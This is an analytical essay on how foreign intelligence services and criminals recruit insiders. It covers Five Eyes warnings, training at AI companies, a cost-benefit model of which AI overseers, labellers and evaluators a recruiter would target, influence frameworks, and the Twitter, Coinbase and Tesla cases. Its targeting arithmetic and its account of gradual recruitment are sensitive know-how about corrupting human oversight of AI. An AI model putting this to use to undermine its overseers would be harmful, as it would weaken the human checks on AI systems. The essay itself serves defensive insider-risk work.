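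On 18 November 2025, MI5 issued an espionage alert to members of both Houses of Parliament and their staff. The alert named two online profiles that officials believed belonged to real headhunters working for Chinese intelligence, according to the UK government's *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK as MI5 issues spy alert*. PBS's *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns* quotes the Speaker of the Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, telling members that the aim was to collect information and "lay the groundwork for long-term relationships". Security Minister Dan Jarvis told the Commons that the intelligence officers often hid behind cover companies or outside headhunters, according to Parallel Parliament's *China Espionage* (2025). The Chinese embassy called the allegations "pure fabrication".

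One of the two accounts had contacted Simon Whelband, a researcher for the MP Neil O'Brien, with a job offer in poor English. O'Brien told the BBC that someone early in their career might take such an offer as genuine, according to Antena 3's *MI5 arată cum spionii chinezi păcălesc militari și angajați din guvernul britanic*, a Romanian report. Whelband's experience suggests that recruiters do not approach only senior people, and that a clumsy approach can still work.

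On 3 June 2026 the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned that Chinese military intelligence officers and their associates were advertising analyst jobs under the names of consultancies, think tanks and recruitment firms. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) summarises the warning. According to the Government of Canada's copy, the supposed employers rank CVs by applicants' likely access to sensitive information and may hold a virtual interview. They then ask for a trial report on a general subject, and later for more privileged material. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* mentions thousands of advertisements, but the bulletin does not give a number.

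An advertisement helps a recruiter assess applicants with little effort. The CV shows what the applicant may be able to reach, the application supplies contact details, and a willingness to write for an unnamed client hints at how the applicant will respond to later requests. Because the trial report is harmless, the applicant also has nothing obvious to report. Applicants who don't yet suspect anything are victims of a trick rather than recruits. The *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* from NZSIS, New Zealand's security service, explains that by the time people become suspicious, they have often shared information they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

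Networking sites may feature so heavily in official warnings partly because online approaches leave records, such as messages from a suspicious account, that agencies can count. Agencies have no such count of conversations at conference dinners, where a state seeking one particular overseer may prefer to make its approach.

### What AI companies tell their staff

In October 2026 Wells, Woo and Bobrowsky of the Wall Street Journal described how AI companies prepare employees for approaches by outsiders. In one scenario OpenAI has presented to its staff, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and starts asking about work. OpenAI has also warned that outsiders might offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or try to seduce employees. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Mint republished the article, and Rhein-Zeitung (2026) carried a German news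 agency's summary dated 15 October.

Some of OpenAI's advice is meant to make employees harder to identify and information harder to see. The company tells them not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has compromised kitchen or cleaning staff. A cleaner can read a whiteboard even if they have no account on the company's systems.

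The article relies largely on people familiar with the training. It is good evidence of what the companies fear but weaker evidence of what has happened to them, because a training scenario need not describe a real approach. One story that OpenAI tells is about a foreign service's attempts to seduce an American diplomat in Russia, not an employee of an AI company. Randy Watt, who heads a security-assessment consultancy, told the reporters that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". The article gives no basis for that number, and his firm sells protection against the problem.

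### When an approach is worth the risk

A simple rule combines the four questions. Let *a* be the chance that the person accepts, *V* the value the recruiter would gain, *r* the chance that the person reports the approach, *L* the recruiter's loss if that happens, and *c* the cost of making the approach. A recruiter who cares only about average results should approach if

*aV* > *rL* + *c*.

*V* depends mostly on what the person can reach, and *c* rises with the difficulty of contact. Suppose that *a* = 0.1, *V* = 10, *L* = 5 and *c* = 0, in any units. The expected gain is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If one person in ten would report the approach, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the approach is worth making. If half would report it, the expected loss is 2.5, so it is not. The approach breaks even when one person in five would report it (*r* = 0.2). Because the chance of acceptance is the same in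 each case, a higher reporting rate can make a workforce a poor target even if its members are no more loyal than before.

Under this rule, a recruiter can also prefer a less willing person who has more access. If the engineer described above and a contractor with *V* = 2 and *a* = 0.4 each have a one-in-ten chance of reporting, the engineer's net value to the recruiter, after the expected loss, is 0.5 and the contractor's is 0.3. If better training raises the engineer's chance of reporting to 0.3, the engineer's net value falls to −0.5, and the untrained contractor becomes the better target.

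Mass messaging makes sense under the same rule because losing a false profile does the recruiter little harm. If *L* is only 0.05 and *r* is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.005, and a target worth 10 justifies a message even if only one person in a thousand would accept, provided that sending it costs less than 0.005. Software that writes the messages would reduce that cost further. The UK government calls espionage alerts one of its main tools for undermining spies' ability to operate. By this reasoning, an alert should do more damage when it names a real headhunter, who can't just open another account under a new name.

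Nobody outside an intelligence service knows the real values, and the recruiter has to guess some of them too. The rule also treats an approach as one decision, but during the recruitment cycle a recruiter can learn about a person through small requests and stop before the proposal. It leaves out the effect of one approach on later ones, though a single report may put a whole team on guard. A service with few officers would pursue only the best of the targets that pass the test.

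Someone who accepts may still deliver nothing useful, get caught, or have reported the approach to security staff and be cooperating on their instructions. The rule also does not apply to volunteers, who made up most of the known spies in Herbig's study of Americans.

### Overseers as targets

AI oversight often depends on small specialist teams. If only one person reviews a certain kind of alert, a recruiter who wants that alert ignored has no one else to approach, so that person's *V* is high. But repeated attempts within a small team are risky for the recruiter. If a recruiter approaches eight colleagues in turn, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 57%. The others would probably hear about the report quickly.

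Outsourced data labellers are in nearly the opposite position. Each usually has little access, but there are many of them, and some find work through online platforms. The Five Eyes agencies warn about "gig work" sites, but their warning concerns people with government or military knowledge and does not mention labellers. A labeller who receives a strange offer may also have no security office to tell, which would keep *r* low.

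A recruiter would probably find labellers more useful for information than for changing a model. One labeller may be enough to reveal what a developer is training. If shifting the grades took a hundred labellers, and each had only a 2% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. The report would help only if it reached the developer through the contractor and the developer recognised its importance.

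Outside evaluators may be the most attractive targets because one person can have access to several companies. If an evaluator in the original example works with three developers, *V* is 30 instead of 10, and the break-even chance of reporting rises from 0.2 to 0.6. At *r* = 0.5, it would therefore be worthwhile to approach the evaluator but not an ordinary employee.

That calculation assumes access is equally valuable at each company, but many evaluators see less than employees do. It also keeps *L* at 5, which is reasonable if the evaluator's report goes only to their own employer. If the report reaches all three developers and each starts looking for the same recruiter, *L* might triple too, and the break-even point would fall back to 0.2. So the developers' willingness to share such reports may matter as much as the evaluator's willingness to make them.

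### Is nationality a good indicator?

Some Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint. The idea is worth taking seriously because a government may find its own citizens easier to contact, and it may be able to offer them something at home or put pressure on their relatives. Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, but there is no public proof that an outsider recruited either of them, and two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

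Some of the most damaging spies betrayed their own countries. Burkett discusses Ames; Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who served the Soviet Union; and Ana Montes, an American defence analyst who spied for Cuba for more than 16 years. An employer that looked only for foreign citizens would have missed all three, but these examples do not show how often nationality helps to identify a spy. Herbig's study cannot answer that either, because it covered only Americans.

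The June 2026 bulletin suggests that recruiters choose people more for their access than for their nationality. The five agencies describe Chinese recruiters pursuing Five Eyes nationals and ranking them by likely access. Governments give most security clearances to their own citizens, so anyone seeking classified information will end up pursuing citizens. AI companies give valuable access to many foreigners, so a recruiter targeting those companies has a wider choice of people.

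The recruiter's nationality can mislead as well. Strike Source examines the case of Yeo, a Singaporean who claimed to represent clients in East Asia while the information he gathered went to the Chinese government. An American who had learned to be wary only of Chinese contacts might have seen no reason to worry. The FISWG pamphlet more sensibly asks staff to report suspicious contacts of any nationality.

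Nationality may be a poor way to choose whom to watch, even if it carries some information. A company might have 10,000 staff, of whom 2,000 come from a country with an active intelligence service. If two in every thousand of those staff would become recruits, compared with one in every thousand of the others, the company should expect four recruits from the first group and eight from everyone else. An employer that watched only the first group would miss two thirds of the recruits and wrongly place 1,996 people under suspicion. The policy might even seem to work, since the employer would find recruits only in the group it watched.

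Whatever part nationality plays in vetting, such a policy could also discourage reporting. Employees who expect an approach from their home country to count against them have a good reason not to report it. In the earlier example, if their chance of reporting fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the outsider's expected gain from approaching them would go from negative to positive.

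## Offers, favours and threats

A recruiter can raise the chance that a target agrees to help an outsider by using money, flattery or a threat, or by holding back the real request until the target has done something smaller. Intelligence officers have two standard accounts of why people agree. One lists the motives a person brings to the relationship, and the other lists the ways a recruiter can influence that person.

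### MICE

MICE stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) traces the acronym's appearance in print to the memoirs of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. According to Burkett, the average CIA officer would still name these four as the reasons people spy, and would think of money first.

Money is the obvious reason Aldrich Ames sold American secrets to Moscow, which paid him an estimated $2.7 million. It also seems to be why Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer with a wife and a mistress to support, began selling secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953. Ideology fits Ana Montes, who took no salary from Cuba and lived on her American government pay. Compromise covers people who have made a mistake and think a foreign service can save them from punishment, as well as victims of sexual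 blackmail. Burkett's category of ego includes people who want recognition and those who want revenge, such as an officer the army has passed over for promotion.

Burkett thinks MICE is no longer useful. He argues that it oversimplifies motivation and encourages intelligence officers to look for weaknesses they can use to control people. An officer who believes a committed agent wants only money may treat the agent as hired help, which may make the agent's information less reliable.

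MICE also explains why people start spying better than it explains why they continue. Ames intended to make only one sale. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's head of counterintelligence at the Soviet embassy, paid him without threatening him, and then told him that his safety was the KGB's main concern. Cherkashin said that to protect Ames, the KGB had to know which of its own people might inform the CIA about him. Ames wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. His need for money explains why he went to the embassy, but it doesn't fully explain why he named those sources.

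The categories are also less distinct than they look. Burkett classes Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, as ideological, but other writers cite him as an example of grievance because he believed his superiors had unfairly denied him a promotion. Both readings may be right. MICE is probably most useful to employers as a reminder that financial checks will miss many of the reasons people betray an organisation.

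### RASCLS

Burkett's alternative draws on six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini set out in *Influence* (1984). The initials spell RASCLS. The signs in the right-hand column below are inferences from Burkett's descriptions, and nobody has tested them as a checklist.

| Principle | Meaning | What an employee might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel that they should repay favours | Gifts or help that the contact had no clear reason to give |
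| Authority | People defer to rank and expertise | A contact who keeps mentioning powerful connections |
| Scarcity | An opportunity seems more valuable if it may soon disappear | Pressure to decide before talking to anyone |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said and done | Requests that grow, with earlier help as the justification |
| Liking | People agree more readily with those they like or resemble | A new friend with a surprising number of shared interests |
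| Social proof | People look to others to judge what is acceptable | Assurances that other people in the same position already help |

Burkett re-examines Popov's case using these principles. Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter, gave him money but also reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter helped him appear competent in his job and encouraged his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed Russia's peasants. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* describes a similar bond. Jerry O'Shea, a former senior intelligence officer, recalls praying with one of his agents, a religious man in a country that did not allow religion.

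RASCLS is better than MICE at explaining how a relationship develops, but the evidence for it is weaker than Burkett suggests. He says that decades of experiments in social psychology support it, but those experiments mostly involved small requests, such as buying a chocolate bar, whereas a recruited spy risks prison. Burkett also applied the principles to his spy cases after the fact. Six principles this broad would fit almost any friendship, and he did not compare his cases with people who received the same treatment and refused.

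RASCLS also does little to explain why a volunteer first makes contact, since no recruiter has tried to influence them at that point. MICE is more helpful here, but neither account explains when persuasion becomes coercion.

### When an offer is really a threat

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test that distinguishes offers from threats by comparing a proposal with a baseline, which is what would happen in the normal and expected course of events if nobody had made the proposal. An offer makes the person better off than the baseline if they accept and leaves them at the baseline if they refuse, while a threat leaves them below the baseline if they refuse.

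However, "expected" can mean what will probably happen or what morally ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a service. The proposal is an offer compared with what would probably happen, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner should not beat the slave at all. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer no beatings, so the proposal is a threat.

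Debt relief is usually an offer. Suppose an evaluator of AI models owes $60,000, and a stranger proposes to pay it in return for an unpublished test result. Refusing would leave the evaluator no worse off than before, so this is an offer, even if the evaluator is desperate. It is a threat if the stranger has bought the debt and will demand early repayment if the evaluator refuses. It is also reasonable to treat it as a threat if the stranger secretly caused the debt, because the evaluator would otherwise have owed nothing.

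The same reasoning applies to a job that depends on a favour. A rival developer that promises an employee a senior post in exchange for confidential files is making a corrupt offer rather than a threat, since the employee had no claim to the post. Suppose instead that the rival gives the employee an unconditional contract, waits until the employee's family has moved abroad, and then asks for the files. The employee can now reasonably expect to keep the job, so making it depend on the files would be a threat.

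The hardest case is when the employee's relatives live under the recruiter's government. An official might say that an employee's parents will have no trouble renewing their passports if the employee cooperates. If that government routinely harasses the families of people who work abroad, this is an offer when compared with what would probably happen otherwise. But the employee would prefer the baseline on which officials treat the parents fairly, so under Nozick's test it is a threat. If the official offers the parents a place at an exclusive hospital to which they had no claim, it is an offer. In practice, the official may only ask how the parents are, and the employee may not be able to tell whether the official meant an offer or a threat.

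A single proposal can contain both an offer and a threat, such as money for cooperating and exposure for refusing. The philosopher Hillel Steiner called such proposals "throffers". The test also does not measure how strong the pressure is, since a very large offer may be harder to refuse than a minor threat.

The distinction between offers and threats still matters to an employer because an employee can refuse an offer without ending up worse off. Most people who receive an offer can therefore follow the advice to "say no and tell security". A threatened employee who follows it risks a real loss, and the company may be unable to protect, for example, a parent in another country.

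### Small favours first

Recruitment is often a gradual process rather than a single decision in which a person weighs the reward against the risk. Burkett describes how small commitments early in the relationship can grow into full recruitment. The classic first item of inside information is an internal telephone directory, which hardly seems worth protecting.

To see why this can work on someone who would have refused the real request, suppose that the risk and guilt of betraying an employer would amount to a harm of 100 for a person, and that the recruiter would pay them 40. Accepting would leave them 60 worse off, so they should refuse. Dividing the betrayal into ten equal parts would not help the recruiter, because each part would bring the person a harm of 10 and a payment of 4.

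Gradual commitment instead starts with favours that are almost no burden, and the person does not know what they will lead to. By the time the real request comes, stopping would also harm the person, who may lose a friend or an income and may fear that someone will reveal what they have already done. If stopping would now mean a loss of 70, carrying on at a loss of 60 is the less bad choice. Someone who had foreseen this would have refused the first favour, when they had nothing to lose by refusing.

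In Nozick's terms, the relationship may begin with offers and end with something close to a threat, even if the recruiter never threatens anyone. Burkett puts more weight on the desire to be consistent than on fear of exposure. He cites research on American prisoners in the Korean War, whose captors got them to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write down these statements, expand on them and defend them. Some prisoners eventually claimed on film to have dropped "germ bombs", and believed for a time that they had committed war crimes. Burkett says that not every prisoner went this far. The behaviour of captives is also only a rough guide to what a free employee would do.

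The sequence can also begin with a large request. Cialdini recalled turning down a boy scout's five-dollar circus ticket and then buying two one-dollar chocolate bars, although he didn't like chocolate. The boy had seemed to make a concession, and Cialdini felt he owed one in return. An employee who refuses to copy a confidential report might then agree to describe it, and afterwards remember mainly that they had refused.

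All this makes reporting difficult. A rule that requires staff to report requests for secrets does not cover the early favours, and by the time someone asks for a secret, the employee may have something to hide.

### The Twitter case

The appeal court's 2024 opinion in the prosecution of Ahmad Abouammo, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo*, describes such a sequence at a technology company in unusual detail. Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa.

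In June 2014 Abouammo arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. Binasaker asked him to help get the prince's account verified. Later, an employee of the prince's foundation asked Abouammo for help with an account impersonating the prince. Such requests were an ordinary part of Abouammo's job.

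That December the two men met in London, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a luxury watch that he later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed an anonymous Twitter account that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker then emailed him a dossier on the account. From December to February, Abouammo repeatedly used an internal tool that displayed the private details of the account's owner.

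In February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo left Twitter in May and later told the FBI that one reason was "mounting pressure" from Saudi government contacts. Binasaker sent another $100,000 that July and again in January 2016.

The relationship took about six months to move from a routine request to the watch and the dossier. The case fits under money in the MICE framework, but that label leaves out the months of legitimate favours and the later pressure. The record of the relationship is also incomplete, because investigators never recovered the two men's WhatsApp messages. The trial judge found no direct evidence that Abouammo had passed on the private details, but did find a significant amount of circumstantial evidence.

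Abouammo also introduced Binasaker to his colleague Alzabarah, who met Binasaker in May 2015 and then repeatedly looked up the same anonymous account. When Twitter questioned Alzabarah, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and got a job at the prince's foundation. TRT World's *US prosecuting Saudis for acting as agents, money laundering and fraud* reports allegations that the recruiters wanted private information on about 6,000 users. No court has tried Alzabarah, but an introduction from a colleague can evidently save a recruiter most of the work of finding a second insider.

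In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, and acquitted him on five fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which equals the asking price of the watch plus two of the three transfers. In December 2024 the appeal court upheld the convictions but ordered a new sentencing. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* lists a hearing for 26 June 2025, and Abouammo left prison that month.

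On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Abouammo's obstruction conviction, one of six (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). When FBI agents visited his home in Seattle, he had created a false invoice to make a payment look like a consulting fee. The justices held that prosecutors should have tried him for this in Seattle, not San Francisco. The ruling left the foreign-agent and fraud convictions in place. The court returned the case to the appeal court for further proceedings (US Supreme Court, 2026, *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States*).

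### Coinbase and Tesla

The criminals who targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appear to have used a simpler method. They offered customer-support workers outside the United States cash for copies of customer records. According to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), the records included names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay.

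Coinbase received the demand on 11 May 2025. In the preceding months, it had already noticed support staff improperly accessing data and dismissed those involved (Paganini, 2025, *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt*). So the company caught some of the insiders, but too late to keep the data from the criminals. The theft affected under 1% of users, or tens of thousands of people (Weiss and Roberts, 2025). The company estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former support agent had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, 2025, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*).

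A much larger offer failed at Tesla. In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, contacted someone he had met some years earlier, an employee at the carmaker's factory in Nevada. According to the FBI's complaint, he flew to the United States, paid for a group outing to Lake Tahoe and then asked the employee to help install malicious software on the company's network. His associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom for it. The offer began at $500,000 and rose to $1 million.

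The employee told Tesla, which told the FBI. The employee then helped the investigators. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles in August. He pleaded guilty in March 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer, and two months later a judge sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

| Company | What the insiders received or heard | Result for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
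| Twitter | A watch and $300,000, most of it after Abouammo had left | A second insider through Abouammo's introduction; private user details, on circumstantial evidence |
| Coinbase | Cash, in amounts that the company's announcement did not give | Customer records, but no ransom |
| Tesla | An offer of $1 million | An arrest and a guilty plea |

These cases suggest that the size of an offer is a poor guide to whether it will succeed, but they do not show that large offers tend to fail. The Tesla offer became public because the employee reported it, and an employee who had quietly accepted a million dollars might never have appeared in a court file.

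Kriuchkov went from first contact to a criminal proposal in a few weeks, so the employee had done little that would have made it hard to refuse. That may have helped the employee refuse, or the employee may simply have been honest, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

### What known spies say about their motives

The best long-run figures on motives come from Herbig's PERSEREC studies of American spies. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) drew on files about 173 people, compiled largely from public sources. Burkett reports Herbig's finding that 47% of the spies active from 1947 to 1979 said they spied for money, compared with 74% in the 1980s.

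Money became a less prominent motive for American spies after the Cold War. Secrecy News (2008) quotes the study's finding about spies who acted from divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause, and adds that 65% of American spies were still native-born. Washingtonian's *The Evolving Motives of American Spies* describes the later group as better educated and more idealistic than their Cold War predecessors. An employer that prepared only for indebted spies like those of the 1980s could miss people who act from loyalty or ideals.

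Espionage also paid badly. In PERSEREC's records up to the start of this century, almost half the offenders received nothing, either because investigators caught them early or because they had not acted for money. Only ten received $100,000 or more. Abouammo was exceptionally well paid by that standard.

Recruitment by coercion was rare in the same records. This probably partly reflects how intelligence services behave. Burkett says CIA training discourages coercion because it produces resentful agents who do only enough to avoid punishment and may turn on the officer. However, he was describing American practice, and he notes that Soviet services used sexual blackmail.

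But coercion may be more common than it appears from the records. Most known American spies volunteered, and almost by definition nobody coerced them into making contact. If 3 of 100 known spies acted under coercion and 65 were volunteers, coercion accounts for 3% of all cases but about 9% of the recruited ones. The second figure is more useful to an employer who wants to know what recruiters do.

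Coerced insiders may also be harder to detect. Ames earned less than $70,000 a year but paid more than $500,000 in cash for a house, and his spending helped to expose him. Someone who cooperates to protect a relative has no new money to spend. They may keep quiet about the threat even after an arrest, because speaking could put the relative in more danger. Someone who reports a threat straight away commits no offence, so they are never recorded in a database of spies.

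Coding motives can also hide coercion. A researcher who reads that a defendant helped the government of a country where their parents live might reasonably record divided loyalties, even if that government had threatened the parents. Burkett counts it as coercion when American law enforcement offers someone cooperation instead of jail, but on Nozick's test this would be an offer if prosecutors were going to bring the charges anyway.

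The records also have a bias towards overstating coercion, because defendants who acted for money may claim they were threatened in the hope of a lighter sentence. Coercion is rare in the records despite this incentive, so it was probably uncommon among the Americans whom investigators caught.

The low rate of coercion among American spies is much less reassuring for AI companies. An intelligence service can coerce people most easily when it has power over them or their families, and foreign governments had little power over the relatives of most native-born Americans. Some of the foreign nationals at AI companies have close family within such a government's reach, so an employer can learn little from the American rate about the risk to those employees, who would be the victims of the threat.

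### What high pay changes

Senior staff at leading AI companies often hold shares worth far more than their salaries, which ought to make these employees expensive to bribe. According to Mint, observers expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to seek a valuation of more than $1 trillion when they list on the stock market.

A simple formula shows how. Let *p* be the chance that an employer discovers the betrayal, *L* what the employee would then lose, and *m* the sum needed to overcome the employee's unwillingness to do it at all. The smallest bribe that could succeed is

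*pL* + *m*.

If an engineer would forfeit $5 million in shares on dismissal, and the chance of discovery is one in five, the shares alone add $1 million to the price. For an outsourced reviewer who would lose $3,000 in wages before finding another job, the same chance of discovery adds only $600. Doubling the reviewer's pay would raise that to $1,200. The reviewer might still refuse any sum, because *m* does not depend on pay, but the employer would be relying almost entirely on the reviewer's honesty.

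Shares deter betrayal only if the employee thinks somebody might discover it, so they protect least against the betrayals that are hardest to notice. If the engineer just had to ignore an alert, and the chance of discovery were one in a hundred, the same $5 million would add only $50,000 to the price.

The effect may also weaken over time. Employees receive shares in stages, and once they have sold them, dismissal costs them much less. Until their shares vest, employees have a reason to stay, even if they have already decided to work for somebody else. If prosecutors are right that Alfozan was waiting for his OpenAI shares before moving to Saudi Arabia, his equity prolonged his access.

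High pay can even help a blackmailer. Randy Watt, the security consultant, told Mint that hostile actors may look for personal secrets they can use against employees. If an employee would lose their job over a secret, the threat to expose it is stronger when the job comes with $5 million in shares.

People also cooperate for reasons that have little to do with money. An overseer who believes that a model should be public, or that nobody should build it, may not care what the company's shares are worth. A larger salary also wouldn't protect an employee's parents from officials in their own country.

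## Grievance and the path to betrayal

A grievance is a felt wrong, usually at work, for which a person blames the organisation. Many people assume that someone with a grievance is easier to recruit. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A grievance weakens a person's loyalty to the organisation.
2. Someone whose loyalty is weak is more likely to agree when an outsider approaches.
3. An employer can therefore find the people most open to recruitment by looking for grievances.

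The first two claims are plausible, although the evidence for them is thin. The conclusion mostly fails even if both are true.

### From grievance to agreement

Some evidence suggests that how an employer treats its staff affects how they behave. Moore, Gardner and Rousseau (2022), in *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, argue that employees who feel supported by their organisation can become more committed to it and trust it more. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), a presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, reports a survey of organisations that share information about insider threats. Insiders misused computer systems less often where staff felt more supported. The result was statistically significant, but only 23 of about 90 organisations took part. It may also reflect that well-run organisations both treat people well and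 have good security, and misusing a computer at work is very different from spying.

People have more than one loyalty. A safety researcher who is furious that managers ignored a test result may feel that way because they care about what the company claims to stand for. The researcher may trust managers less but feel as loyal as ever to colleagues and the public. A foreign intelligence service would still have to overcome those loyalties.

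A grievance can help a recruiter even if it doesn't make anyone more willing to cooperate. Staff who resent their managers may be less likely to report an approach, and a lower reporting rate can be enough to make the approach worth the risk. The effect depends on what the grievance is about. Someone who thinks the company is careless about security might report a suspicious stranger at once, because the incident would support their complaint.

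An aggrieved employee can resign, complain, sabotage systems or try to sell secrets. *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) reports that Brian Regan, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, faced retirement with $116,000 of debt and felt that he deserved more than his small pension. He tried to sell classified documents to Iraq, China and Libya, and officers arrested him at an airport near Washington in August 2001 as he was leaving for Zurich with the coded coordinates of missile sites. His grievance helps to explain why he volunteered, but it doesn't show that he would have agreed if a stranger had approached him, and his debts may have mattered more than his resentment.

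### The critical-path model

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article in the CIA's journal, Shaw and Sellers (2015) give one of the best-known accounts of how trouble at work turns into harm. They reviewed past cases of spying, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence, and found four elements that tend to appear in roughly the same order.

The path begins with predispositions, which people bring to the job. These include a history of breaking rules, difficulty getting on with others, health problems that affect judgement, and contact with people hostile to the organisation. Shaw and Sellers also count travel to or emigration from places linked to an adversary, and even contacts fully explained by a previous job. By that standard, many AI researchers who have studied or worked in several countries would have at least one predisposition.

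The person then faces stressors, which can be personal, professional or financial and need not involve a grievance. Thomas Dolce, a civilian US Army employee, did most of his spying during the three years in which his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death. In the interview that Shaw and Sellers quote, he doesn't blame the Army for any of this.

Under pressure, the person starts to behave in ways that colleagues or managers can see, such as arguing, missing work, breaking security rules or failing to report foreign travel.

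Managers may then make things worse by ignoring the behaviour, investigating it badly or dismissing the person abruptly. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for monitoring executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him when they dealt with him. Band and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, the "trust trap", in which an employer that finds no problems trusts its staff more, checks them less and so finds even fewer problems.

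Risk rises as these elements accumulate, but Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever do harm, and that a good response can take someone off the path. The point about response is the most useful part of the model, because managers can change how they respond even when they can't change an employee's history or private life.

The model is much weaker at predicting who will betray an employer. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 analysis in which 78% of insiders had at least one negative event at work before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over secrets. But ordinary employees have such events too. If 40% of all staff had at least one in any given year, independently of other years, 78% would have had one within three years and 92% within five. To show that negative events at work lead to espionage,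 researchers would need to compare spies with similar employees who never betrayed anyone.

Shaw and Sellers also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This is hard to disprove, since investigators who search the life of anyone they have arrested will probably find something abnormal. It is also a risky belief for an AI company, because a well-adjusted engineer whose parents live under a hostile government may do serious harm if that government threatens them. Shaw and Sellers say that the science is in its infancy and that its ability to predict harmful acts is not well established. They still suggest that intelligence officers could use the same kind of score to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment, which assumes that the signs of a future insider are also signs that someone would agree to be recruited.

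### Saboteurs and spies

Much of the best evidence about grievance comes from sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in which insiders attacked American organisations between 1996 and 2002. It was a joint project of the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon. Most of the organisations attacked were private companies, and nearly two thirds were in information technology or telecommunications. The researchers worked backwards from the damage, using court records, investigators' files and interviews.

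| Finding about the saboteurs | Share |
|---|---|
| A specific event or series of events triggered the attack | 92% |
| They held a grievance beforehand | 85% |
| They wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% |
| Their behaviour had already worried someone | 80% |
| They had left the organisation before the attack | 59% |
| Other people saw them as disgruntled | 57% |

The 92% figure for triggering events includes events outside work. Keeney and colleagues report that negative events at work triggered most of the attacks, but they give no single figure for these. They list dismissal (47%), disputes with a current or former employer (20%) and demotion or transfer (13%). They also found that 85% of the saboteurs held a grievance and that 92% of those grievances were about work, which would mean that about 78% of all the saboteurs had a work-related grievance.

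The choice of cases partly explains these high numbers. Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, and people who set out to damage an employer usually have something against it. An evaluator who took a bribe to soften a test result would not have been in the sample.

Later writers have also overstated the role of dismissal. Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical-infrastructure systems. In Keeney and colleagues' sample, 59% of the saboteurs were former staff or contractors, and employers had fired 48% of those, or about 28% of all the saboteurs.

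Band and colleagues compared 30 sabotage cases, many of them from the same study, with nine cases of espionage. They concluded that one general model could describe both, since saboteurs and spies tended to have predispositions, break rules and work for employers who missed the signs. But they also found differences that matter for recruitment. All but one of the saboteurs had been under significant stress before the attack, compared with six of the nine spies. The saboteurs were more often disgruntled, while the spies more often needed money. Outsiders rarely influenced the saboteurs but strongly influenced some of the spies. Nine spies are too few to estimate a rate, especially as the project's sponsor picked cases that involved computers. Still, the comparison suggests that findings about angry saboteurs, even well-supported ones, are only weak evidence about recruits.

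A recruit also has more need than a saboteur to stay employed. Most of the saboteurs attacked once, and only 43% of those in Keeney and colleagues' study still had authorised access at the time. A recruiter usually wants someone who will keep their job and attract no attention. An evaluator who shouts at the head of research and expects to be out of work next month may be willing to help, but will soon have little to offer.

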